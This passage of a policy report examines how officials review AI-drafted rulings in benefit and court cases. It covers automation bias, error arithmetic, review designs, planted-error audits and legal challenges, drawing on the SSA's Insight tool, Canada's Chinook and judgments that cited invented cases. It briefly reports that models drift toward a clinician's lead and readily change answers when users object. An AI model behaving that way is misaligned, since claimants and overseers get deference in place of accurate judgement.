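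The study was a simulation with only twenty doctors, and a reply to a patient is much shorter than a ruling. But the doctors' task was more like a referee's than the law students' was, because the doctors had to notice for themselves what was wrong in a finished text.

### Checking what is written

Omissions are harder to find in a draft than visible errors, and Williams argues that reviewing the output can't reveal them even in principle. This is slightly too strong for a referee who heard the testimony and may remember a detail the draft leaves out, such as a fire exit. It applies much better to a caseworker who did not conduct the interview.

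Medical evidence supports the concern. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-generated clinical notes, reports that serious errors survive review even in simulations and that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. In another medical study, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI summaries contained invented material in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. At that omission rate, an official who reviewed five summaries a day would meet an omission about once every six working days, and it would be natural to stop looking for omissions after several days without one.

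### Time, effort and lost practice

Reviewers are also less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A referee who disagrees with a draft may have to rewrite several pages, and in Nevada the disagreement also triggers an investigation.

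An adjudicator with a full calendar can sign a bad AI draft in seconds, but correcting it could take longer than writing a ruling from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own.

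Loss of skill would develop more slowly. A referee writing a ruling on a worker who fled domestic violence has to find the exception, work out what it requires and look for the evidence. A referee who has only reviewed drafts may never have done this, and so may not notice when a draft omits the exception. Experienced referees could also get out of practice, and the office would have to rely on them if the tool went down during a surge in claims.

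This prediction is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on adjudicators. The law students' session lasted four hours, including the training. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could at least show whether staff check less carefully as they get used to the assistant.

### Rejecting sound drafts

Reviewers can do as much damage by rejecting correct suggestions as by accepting wrong ones. In the food stamp experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the researchers chose the chatbot's answers in advance to control how often it was right. When at least 96 per cent of the suggestions were correct, caseworkers answered 76 per cent of questions correctly on average, 20 percentage points less than if they had copied every suggestion.

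On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct chatbot suggestions scored 65 per cent, against 22 per cent for those without help. The first group still got about a third of these questions wrong despite being shown the right answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and suggest that caseworkers may have distrusted the chatbot or been unable to judge its quality. Some may not have been concentrating, since 37 per cent of participants failed an attention check.

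Caseworkers in the same experiment also made the opposite mistake. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. Reviewers need to be able to tell which drafts are wrong, because telling them to be more or less sceptical would probably reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

Earlier research found that judges often rejected statistical risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that work, describes the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. Judges followed the score's recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. In another study of 62 judges, some improved on the algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

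The review concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, and that in Virginia the recommendations became less influential over time. But a judge given a risk score still has to decide what to do and why, and can override the score with little extra work. A machine draft supplies both the decision and the reasons, so officials may well defer to it more.

### How many wrong decisions get through

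Suppose a tool writes 10,000 drafts, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and reviewers correct 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Reviewers then correct 700 of the 1,000 wrong drafts, and the other 300 go out as decisions.

Whether 300 wrong decisions is a good result depends on how many the same officials would make without the tool. If they would get 10 per cent of cases wrong, the tool and the review together prevent 700 wrong decisions. If the officials' error rate would be only 2 per cent, the tool and the review add 100.

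The figure of 300 also assumes that reviewers never spoil a sound draft. To include those errors, let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and s the share of sound drafts that they make wrong. The share of wrong decisions is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

If reviewers spoil 2 per cent of the 9,000 sound drafts, they add 180 errors, and the total rises to 480. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

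| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts corrected | Sound drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10% | 70% | 2% | 1,000 | 480 |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 1,000 | 880 |
| 2% | 30% | 2% | 200 | 336 |

The doctors corrected roughly 30 per cent of errors. If officials did the same with a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, their review would remove few errors on balance. If the tool were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, review would make the decisions worse, because out of 10,000 drafts officials would correct 60 and spoil 196. The law may still require an official to decide, but in that case the agency couldn't claim that review protects claimants from mistakes.

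For a standard like good cause, a draft counts as wrong only if no competent referee should sign it. When a referee replaces one defensible outcome with another, the change does not count as correcting or introducing an error.

The average also doesn't show which errors get past review. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 wrong drafts contain a visible fault and reviewers catch 630 of them, while the other 300 leave out something important and reviewers catch only 70. The overall rate is still 70 per cent, but 230 of the 300 wrong decisions that go out contain omissions, which the claimant may not notice from the letter either.

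### Whether review is mainly cover

Some critics argue that human oversight does more to make a faulty tool acceptable than to correct it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In two experiments, 7,651 people rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

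Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight may lend legitimacy to a flawed process. Kémy Adé's refusal letter, which said that an officer had verified the content, looks like an example. Williams makes a related complaint that when courts and bar associations can't find evidence that a tool is reliable, they prescribe training, checklists and review instead, and leave the people with the fewest resources to discover the tool's faults.

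Formal responsibility for a document doesn't guarantee that anyone properly checks it. *Flow-by-Flow* recounts a case in which a lawyer filed invented precedents without catching them, and the trial court also missed the error and relied on them in its order. An appeal court vacated the order.

Defenders of review reply that these failures come from rushed or indifferent reviewers, and that trained reviewers with enough time and authority do catch errors. They have some good evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on work that matched their jobs, while five of the nine with it used online workers who had no stake in the task. In *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 per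 cent to 7.8 per cent. This is far better than the doctors did with AI replies, though a misheard word is probably easier to spot than a plausible false statement.

Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave West Point cadets and members of the public an identification task with an AI adviser. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. This is only suggestive, because cadets differ from the public in more than training. The Pakistani trial by Mehmood and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because it randomly assigned the training. Judges trained specifically on JudgeGPT used it more to write summaries and improve text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to check.

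About a fifth of the prompts asked JudgeGPT to do a substantive part of the judge's work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance. Appeals did not increase, but it will take years to see how many of the judgments higher courts reverse.

The defenders are probably right about visible errors of fact, especially when the reviewer can check the source directly. Their case is much weaker for omissions and for the weighing of factors under an open-textured standard. None of these experiments tested either in a full draft ruling. Their case also depends on conditions that cost money. An agency that halved its review time would save on staff and, if Chen and colleagues are right, most of the public would think its decisions just as fair.

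## How review of drafts can be organised

An agency that buys a drafting tool also has to choose when its officials will see the drafts. Nevada's referees receive a complete draft ruling and then check it. The same software could withhold its draft until the referee has decided, write only the reasons, set out the arguments for both sides, or check a ruling the referee wrote.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
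|---|---|---|
| Referee reads the draft first | Slow writing and backlogs | Referee may adopt an answer before forming one |
| Referee records findings and outcome, then reads the draft | Anchoring | Referee has to think the case through without help |
| Referee decides, model writes the reasons | Model choosing the outcome | Model may justify a bad decision |
| Model writes two drafts with opposite outcomes | One-sided account of the case | Twice the reading, and easy cases may look close |
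| Referee writes, machine checks | Slips in the referee's own text | Saves little writing |

### Before or after the referee decides

Reading the draft first saves the most time, and it can work well when the referee only has to confirm a date or a balance, as in the Los Angeles study of law students. It is riskier when the referee has to decide whether there was good cause, because often nothing in the file can prove the draft wrong.

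The order of reading can matter even when people read everything. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading an AI summary and other customers' reviews. The summary had more influence on those who read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Rating a product is very different from deciding an appeal, but an agency could easily act on this finding by having reviewers read the exhibits and the referee's hearing notes before the draft.

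A stricter arrangement keeps the draft hidden until the referee has recorded the main findings and an outcome. The evidence that this helps is promising but limited. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's output "not entirely clear", but cites a large study by Green and Chen in which it improved the joint performance of people and AI.

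If referees record an outcome before seeing the draft, the appeals office can also measure the tool's influence. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a workplace experiment that showed people the AI's recommendation only after they had made a choice, because otherwise nobody could tell whether someone who agreed with the AI had followed it. In an appeals office, the referee's first outcome might conflict with the draft in 150 of 1,000 appeals, and the referee might switch in 60 of those. The draft would then have changed 6 per cent of outcomes, and a panel could review those 60 files to see whether the changes were improvements.

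The drawback is that the tool saves writing time but little thinking time. Food stamp caseworkers rejected many correct suggestions, and a referee who has already committed to an answer may be even more reluctant to accept them. A referee in a hurry could also type "deny" just to unlock the draft. Requiring the referee to enter the two or three facts that decided the case would make this harder.

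Some agencies may prefer that the referee approve or correct each finding before seeing the model's conclusion. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a step-by-step workflow of this kind and found that its success depended on people making good decisions at the intermediate steps. A referee who approves the findings without checking them would gain little from this workflow.

### Reasons for a decision already made

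If the referee decides and the model writes only the reasons, a person clearly chooses the outcome. Social Security's disability judges have long worked this way with human decision writers. But a human writer who can't justify the outcome may go back to the judge, and judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover the same problem. A model may instead write the best available argument for the outcome. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that, in medicine, models tend to follow a doctor's lead whether it is right or wrong.

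An agency can reduce this risk by making the tool write only from findings the referee has recorded. If the referee enters "good cause" without a finding on the hotline, the tool should prompt the referee for one instead of supplying its own. The requirement-by-requirement system that Afane and colleagues built in Colorado could do part of this.

Two opposing drafts would stop the referee from relying on a single fluent account. In the warehouse case, one draft would emphasise the hotline and the other the blocked fire exit. The tests on split appeals showed that models can write convincingly on both sides, so even a hopeless appeal would come with a respectable draft in its favour. The tool should randomise which draft comes first, since order affected the models that acted as judges and may affect people too. No trial appears to have tested opposing drafts on adjudicators. A simpler version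 would be a single page with the strongest points against the outcome the referee has recorded.

### Social Security's Insight software

The best-documented case of a machine checking human drafts is Insight, software that the US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses to check disability decisions for about 30 quality issues. In 2022, SSA had roughly 1,500 judges in 162 hearing offices. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how Insight came about. The account is detailed but not independent, because Kurt Glaze invented Insight and a co-author helped run the appeals office where it started.

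That office had already built an electronic form that guided its analysts through about 2,000 possible types of decision and stored their answers as data. The data showed where judges made errors. Nearly all were inadvertent, and many probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result. The office also raised its output from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, which let it move about 6 per cent of its staff to long-term analytical projects. Glaze, a staff attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed Insight in 2015.

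A decision writer or judge runs Insight by clicking a button. The software extracts the findings and reasons from the text, fetches the claimant's details from SSA's case system, and applies fixed rules and machine learning. If the decision cites a regulation for a particular age group, for example, Insight checks that age group against the claimant's date of birth. Each alert links to the relevant policy. Insight does not recommend an outcome or a way to fix the problem, and users see a reminder in the interface that an alert is only a starting point. Hearing offices use it before a decision goes out, and appeals analysts use it on decisions under review.

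Insight depends on the predictable structure of disability decisions. The judge asks in a fixed order whether the claimant is working, has a severe impairment, has a condition as serious as those on an official list, can do their old job, and can do any other job. A template puts the answers in the same places every time. An unemployment ruling on good cause has no such sequence, so a similar checker for Nevada would have less structure to rely on.

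The appeals office compared about 50,000 cases from the first five months when all its analysts could use Insight. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) reports the results.

| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that analysts recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

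Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case on average. The differences are large, but analysts chose whether to use Insight and did so 55 to 60 per cent of the time, and more careful analysts may have used it more often. Insight also didn't work on dismissals or partly favourable decisions, so users and non-users may have handled different kinds of case. A second study looked at two types of alert and found that more than 86 per cent of the alerts identified a real problem, but that figure doesn't measure how many problems Insight missed.

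The evidence from hearing offices is weaker, although this is where a check could stop a bad decision before it is issued. SSA finished introducing Insight there in September 2018 and required decision writers to use it for fully favourable decisions. It tracked how often they ran the software and which alerts came up, but not whether the decisions improved. The auditors therefore couldn't tell whether the appeals office was sending fewer decisions back to judges. SSA had expected this reduction, but told the auditors in 2019 that Insight could not guarantee it. By then, SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on the software.

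About three-quarters of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey found the alerts useful, but views on speed differed by office. In the appeals office, 75 users felt that Insight made them faster and 15 that it made them slower. In hearing offices, seven felt that it made them faster and 16 that it made them slower. One user explained that most alerts came after the writer had finished, so acting on them meant rewriting part of the decision. A checker that works while the referee is still writing might avoid this.

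Insight's most serious limit is that it checks only the text of the decision and data in the case system, not the full medical evidence. A decision that left out a crucial hospital report could pass every check. The auditors also found that SSA's policy office had never reviewed the alerts to confirm that they reflected agency policy. SSA agreed to arrange a review.

Judges' offices and the appeals office were still using Insight in April 2025, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). At that time, the Social Security Administration (SSA) regarded generative AI for writing decisions as a possible future use. It was also completing the rollout of software that records and transcribes every hearing (SSA, *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings*, 2025). *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*,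 a project page from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, describes a $1.98 million project, begun in October 2024, to flag possible problems in the reasoning of disability decisions and give adjudicators feedback as they work.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has not announced that a language model drafts its judges' decisions. In its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued in August, the agency was still asking outsiders how to expand its use of AI, including agents, and how to balance speed with accountability.

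### Controls around the draft

Under any arrangement, every finding in a draft should link to the page or the minute of the recording that supports it. The Home Office's pilot summaries had no such links. Links don't show what a draft leaves out, so the tool should also list every exhibit that the draft doesn't cite. An ordinary program can produce this list, and it would have shown the documents that Nevada's tool overlooked in testing.

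The parties can find omissions that the referee can't. An agency could send them the draft's statement of facts, without the outcome, and ask what is wrong or missing. SSA already does something similar when new evidence enters a file after a hearing, sending a "proffer letter" that lets the claimant respond before the decision, as *Social Security Expands Online Tools and Notices for Disability Claims* (2026) explains. For cases without an evidentiary hearing, ACUS recommends notifying parties of a proposed decision and its reasons in time for them to contest it.

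To keep parties from arguing the whole case again, the agency can limit their comments on the draft to the existing record and set a short deadline. It shouldn't treat silence as agreement, because many claimants have no lawyer and some won't understand the letter. Comments should go to the referee rather than straight into the tool, since some models readily change their answers when a user objects.

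A tester can find out whether referees are checking drafts properly by planting known errors in some of them. One draft might attribute the supervisor's testimony to the worker, and another might leave out an exhibit. The software must prevent anyone from issuing an altered draft. The test also needs sound drafts, because a referee who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

An overall accuracy score can hide a tendency to say yes or no. To separate this tendency from skill, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on forms of AI assistance, uses two measures from signal detection theory. Applied to drafts, they are

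d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of faulty drafts the referee rejects and F is the share of sound drafts the referee rejects. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A higher d′ means that the referee is better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. A higher c means that the referee is more reluctant to reject anything.

| Invented referee | Faulty drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | d′ | c |
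|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Carla | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Ben and Carla miss the same share of faulty drafts but need different help. Ben can tell good drafts from bad as well as Ana can, but he objects only when he is very sure, perhaps because objecting creates work for him. Carla has more trouble recognising faults, so she may need training or more time. Real results would be less clear, because a referee who caught 14 of 20 planted errors in a year could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. These tests are therefore better for judging an office than for disciplining a person.

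The office should also log the referee's first outcome, the draft's outcome, the final outcome and any changes to the findings. A count of edited words is much less useful, because a referee can correct punctuation and leave a false finding in place. Glaze and colleagues favour recording staff's work automatically, but suggest that managers promise not to use the data in performance evaluations. Nevada investigates disagreements, and could also investigate a random sample of the drafts that referees sign unchanged.

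Some errors will remain after all of this, so a second referee should decide a random sample of appeals from the recording, without seeing the draft or the first ruling. At three hours each, checking 2 per cent of 10,000 rulings a year would take 600 hours. Since the 2011 fiscal year, SSA has reviewed a random sample of favourable hearing decisions before paying claimants. The sample covered 1.6 per cent of those decisions in 2014 and 2015. A sample of favourable decisions can reveal wrongful awards but not wrongful denials, so a drafting office should sample both awards and denials.

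When a second referee decides a case differently from the first, that doesn't prove either made a mistake. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the chance of winning a typical disability appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. An agency should measure how often its referees disagree before it introduces AI drafts, because without that baseline it can't tell whether the drafts have changed decisions.

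All these controls take time, and caseload targets determine how much is available. If a referee has 20 hours a week for writing decisions and careful review takes 85 minutes, the referee can issue 14 rulings. A target of 25 leaves 48 minutes for each. ACUS recommends that productivity targets should not lead staff to act in ways that harm the quality or fairness of decisions. The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that judges are completing nearly 20 per cent more cases per day. If their hours haven't changed, they have about 17 per cent less time for each case, which is harmless only if the reduction came from tasks other than judging.

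A minimum review time helps a little. It should depend on the length of the hearing and the number of exhibits, because ten minutes is plenty for an appeal that was filed late but too little for a five-hour hearing. A timer records only that the draft was open on the screen, so a minimum time works best alongside planted errors.

### Routing by the amount of judgement

Few offices would have the resources to apply every control in every case, and many cases don't need them. Routing issues separately makes more sense than routing whole cases, because one late appeal can involve both Nevada's 11-day limit and the exception for good cause.

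| Issue | Before the referee decides | After the referee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline or benefit formula | A program calculates the result, and the referee checks the dates and amounts | Model writes it up |
| Defined exception, such as domestic violence | Tool quotes every passage that might be relevant | Model drafts the reasons |
| Good cause or misconduct | Referee works from the record alone | Tool argues the other side, then drafts the reasons |
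| Credibility or length of a penalty | Referee works from the record alone | Referee writes the reasons, and the tool checks them |

Software that sorts case files can also influence decisions. To move likely winners up the queue, SSA's appeals office once used a model to estimate which claimants waiting for a hearing would probably win. The office didn't show adjudicators the estimates, to avoid prejudicing them. This was wise, because the model identified about 10 per cent of cases as likely wins, while judges normally allowed only 2.5 to 3 per cent outright. A wrong estimate affected a claimant's place in the queue, but the judge could not rely on it.

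An agency might also withhold drafts in the kinds of cases the tool often gets wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this idea by hiding inaccurate predictions from some clinicians. False negatives increased, according to the paper's full title. Referees who received no draft might likewise overlook a ground for benefits, so the tool should still give them a list of issues to consider. Referees and parties should be able to request fuller review, and the agency should also give it to a random sample of the cases sorted as easy, in case the sorting is wrong.

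### The warehouse claim from start to finish

In the warehouse case, the agency mails its refusal on Monday 2 March and the worker appeals on Thursday 12 March. A program excludes the day of mailing, counts 11 days to the deadline, Friday 13 March, and marks the appeal as on time. The referee checks the mailing and appeal dates.

Before the hearing, the tool lists the legally relevant facts. The referee asks what was blocking the fire exit, whom the worker told and what a call to the hotline would have achieved. She also asks whether anything outside work contributed to the decision to quit, which could bring out facts relevant to the domestic violence exception.

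After the hearing, the referee spends 20 minutes recording her findings. The exit was blocked on most evening shifts. The worker remembers what prompted each of her two complaints, so she probably did make both. A manager checks the hotline's mailbox the next morning. The referee enters "good cause" and the software locks the note.

The tool now produces a statement of facts with links to the recording, and a list of exhibits the statement doesn't cite. The referee opens one of these, the hotline log, sees that the last safety call went unanswered for four days, and adds this to the statement. Checking the statement takes her 25 minutes.

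Both parties receive the statement and have five working days to comment. The employer has no corrections. The worker replies that the statement puts her first complaint after the near miss, although she testified that it came before. The referee spends ten minutes on the comments, plays that part of the recording and finds that she is right. The correction matters because it means the employer had a warning before the near miss.

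Next, the tool sets out the best case for denying benefits, which is that the employer had told everyone about the hotline and the claimant never tried it. The referee considers this for ten minutes and keeps her outcome, because a call would not have cleared the exit that night. The model drafts the ruling from her findings only after this. A checker confirms that the draft cites the statute on quitting and deals with the hotline. The referee spends the last 20 minutes checking the text and rewriting two sentences about why it was reasonable to rely on the supervisor, then signs.

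She has spent 85 minutes on the ruling, a little under half of DETR's three-hour average without the tool but well above the 10 to 30 minutes DETR expects review to take. These times are guesses, and a trial would have to test them. The comment period adds a week, which still fits within the 30 days referees have to issue a decision.

This appeal is also in the 2 per cent sample. A second referee listens to the recording and would deny benefits, because he thinks the claimant should have called the hotline before quitting. The signed ruling stands, since both views may be lawful. The office records the disagreement, and if more disagreements about hotlines follow, it will need to settle the question for all cases. ACUS recommends precedential decisions or new rules for recurring issues.

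## Who counts as the decision-maker in law

A referee who records her findings before she sees a draft has clearly decided the warehouse appeal herself. If she instead opens a finished ruling, agrees with it and signs, it is less clear who made the decision. A worker who lost that way might argue in court that nobody with legal authority had decided her case. Courts have rarely had to address this argument when a language model wrote the draft, but they have long had rules about the use of assistants and stock paragraphs, and they have begun to apply those rules to software.

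### The grounds for a challenge

Improper delegation is the most direct complaint. When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, that official can't hand it to someone else unless the law allows it. Nevada's statute gives these appeals to a referee, so neither a clerk nor a model can decide one, though both may help. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but accepted that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first.

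An official can also keep the power to decide but fail to use it. The law therefore requires officials to give genuine consideration, which means applying their own minds to the evidence and arguments. The British barristers who advised the Open Rights Group on asylum summaries relied mainly on this duty. A referee who never learns that the fire exit was blocked has breached it, even if she chose the outcome without pressure to follow the draft.

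The worker could also challenge the reasons as inadequate, though their quality doesn't reliably show whether the referee thought about the case. Finally, the worker could complain that nobody told her about the model, so she couldn't check its work or object to it.

Winning the argument about delegation doesn't always help the person affected. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 Australian case, a tax officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter that seemed to let a man settle his tax debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An employer might make the same argument against a worker who won benefits in a ruling the referee never read.

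### An invented case in a South African judgment

The best-known recent case involves a court, not an agency. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) began when a divorced father tried to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, ruled against him. In a second judgment, the acting judge ordered that the children stay at their school while the father tried to appeal. Shortly before the hearing on that order in May 2026, the father's lawyers filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the second judgment, though the court's own table has 12.

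Some entries in the table are real cases with citations that lead elsewhere, and others are real cases with quotations taken from other cases. The acting judge cited one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs, but it does not exist. Both sides agreed that the errors were real and that the mother's barrister had not supplied them.

All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two thought it was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to answer. Opperman decided the question again using real authorities, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge to the body that disciplines lawyers.

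Opperman added that if the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", the father would have been denied his constitutional right to a hearing before a court. This remark does not bind later courts, since the case did not depend on it, but the law firm Webber Wentzel believes it will be influential. In *The right to a human judge*, the firm argues that South Africa's constitution requires a human judge because it provides for appointing a suitable "woman or man" who must swear an oath. The firm would treat a judgment as machine-made if the judge relied on a model so heavily that the real consideration happened outside the judge's mind. The constitutional right to a hearing also covers independent tribunals where appropriate, so a similar argument could apply to some administrative adjudicators.

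India's Supreme Court had taken a much harder line four weeks earlier in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quotes. The court set aside a ruling of the National Company Law Tribunal and the appeal decision that had confirmed it. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the precedents affected the result.

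India's rule is easier for a party to use because the party must prove only that the material is fake and that the decision relied on it, not that the judge let a machine decide. But the rule penalizes the winning party for someone else's mistake. If the warehouse worker's award contained one invented precedent alongside sound findings, she would lose it and have to wait for a new hearing. Opperman's approach would protect her better, at least where the facts are settled. If the draft got the testimony wrong, a court that had not heard the witnesses might still have to send the case back.

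A court can avoid this choice if it steps in early enough. LSSA's *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026), a bulletin from South Africa's law society, describes how the Labour Court paused disciplinary proceedings at a municipality after the chairperson relied on fictitious cases in a ruling. There was no final decision yet, so the pause did not deprive anyone of one.

### A tax judge who disclosed his use of AI

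In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a decision of Britain's First-tier Tribunal, the judge, Christopher McNall, wrote that he had used AI. The dispute was about which documents the tax authority, HMRC, had to give 11 taxpayers contesting bills totalling about £15 million. McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, inside the judiciary's private system, mainly to summarise documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI.

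He thought the case suited this approach because he decided it on paper, heard no witnesses and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. The case therefore only weakly supports using a model in the warehouse appeal, where the referee may have to decide whose account of the complaints to believe.

McNall applied a test from an earlier tax case, which requires it to be clear "from a fair reading of the decision" that the judge exercised independent judgement. His decision passes easily, and there is no reason to doubt his statement that "I am the decision-maker". He offered five possible explanations for letters missing from HMRC's case, narrowed two of the taxpayers' requests and refused another.

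The test is less useful for identifying a judge who did not really decide, because a model could also list possible explanations and choose a compromise between the parties. The decision appears to contain independent judgement, but readers cannot tell from the text where that judgement came from. McNall's disclosure is better evidence of who decided than his prose is, although readers still have to take his word that he checked the summaries.

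### Canadian visa officers and Chinook

The largest group of cases concerns Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which uses a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications. According to Karas and Asadi (2026) in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, IRCC describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays information from the case system, uses no AI and cannot recommend an outcome. One module sorts an applicant's details into columns, and another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that the officer can adapt.

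In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that AI had made the decision. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made it. The judge accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence" (quoted by BC Injury Law), but held that the use of AI was "irrelevant" (reported by CILA) because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to review whether it was fair and reasonable. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, criticizes several rulings for wrongly linking the Chinook tool to AI, but supports the holding that an officer's use of the tool doesn't matter.

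The Federal Court's *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) concerned another refused work permit. Raja argued that Chinook let officers produce notes too quickly for a fair assessment. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss anything important. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a later challenge that failed for much the same reason. The family members in that case had received nearly identical reasons, but they had also submitted the same documents.

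Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a study permit were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical, not because the officer had used stock phrases. In *Khosravi*, the same judge found that an officer had not properly considered a woman's detailed study plan. He warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer an incomplete view of the file, though he did not find that Chinook had caused the failure in this case. The warning would apply equally to a machine summary that left out part of an asylum interview.

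*Mehrara* (2024) shows the difference between the two kinds of argument most clearly. A 38-year-old workshop manager from Iran wanted to study in Canada, but the officer could not see how the course fitted her career, even though she had explained this in detail. The Federal Court set aside the refusal but rejected her claims that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion or made the process unfair.

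According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judge called the fettering argument "speculative". He also held that IRCC did not have to produce the officer's working notes or the Chinook spreadsheet. The notes were evidence of the officer's thoughts, which the judge considered only marginally relevant to whether the reasons were good enough. But he warned that routinely deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice.

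These rulings make it unlikely that a Canadian court would strike down a decision merely because a model had drafted it, but they apply less directly to machine drafts than they might seem to. According to IRCC, Chinook organises a file and supplies standard wording. Nevada's tool generates reasons for the particular case and recommends who should win. It was easier to find that an officer had made the decision when the tool was a spreadsheet than it would be if the tool had drafted a complete ruling.

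### Arbitrary decisions in the United States

An American court would probably look at the quality of a federal agency's decision before it asked who wrote it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, apply that test to agencies that might use language models to write general regulations. The main categories of arbitrary action that the Supreme Court set out in *State Farm* (1983) would also fit a bad AI-drafted ruling.

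| Arbitrary action | How a machine draft might fail |
|---|---|
| Relies on a factor the legislature did not intend | Denies benefits because the worker complained orally, when the law does not require writing |
| Ignores an important aspect of the problem | Never mentions the blocked fire exit |
| Gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence | Finds that she never complained, although her supervisor admits that she did |
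| Is too implausible to be a difference of opinion | Describes an immunologist as a builder of control panels |

Ascher and Lewis also argue that an agency acts unlawfully if its officials rubber-stamp a model's work, because the law requires them to consider the relevant material. They cite an appeal court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries of public comments may breach this duty. A hearing summary that left out most of one party's case would be a close parallel.

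Another argument is that an agency must explain how it chose, instructed and tested an AI model, as it must when it relies on a mathematical model. This requirement is harder to apply to individual cases, because nobody would expect a ruling on one worker's benefits to include a technical report. The agency could publish its test results once, and referees could cite them.

The Act covers federal agencies such as the immigration courts and the Social Security Administration, but not a referee employed by Nevada. The warehouse worker would have to rely on state law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. Federal law also requires states to offer people denied unemployment benefits a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. She could argue that a referee who signed without reading had not given her one.

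### Automated decisions and high-risk AI in Europe

In European Union law, it matters more whether a person took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Regulators have long advised that token human involvement does not take a decision outside the article, and that the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the result.

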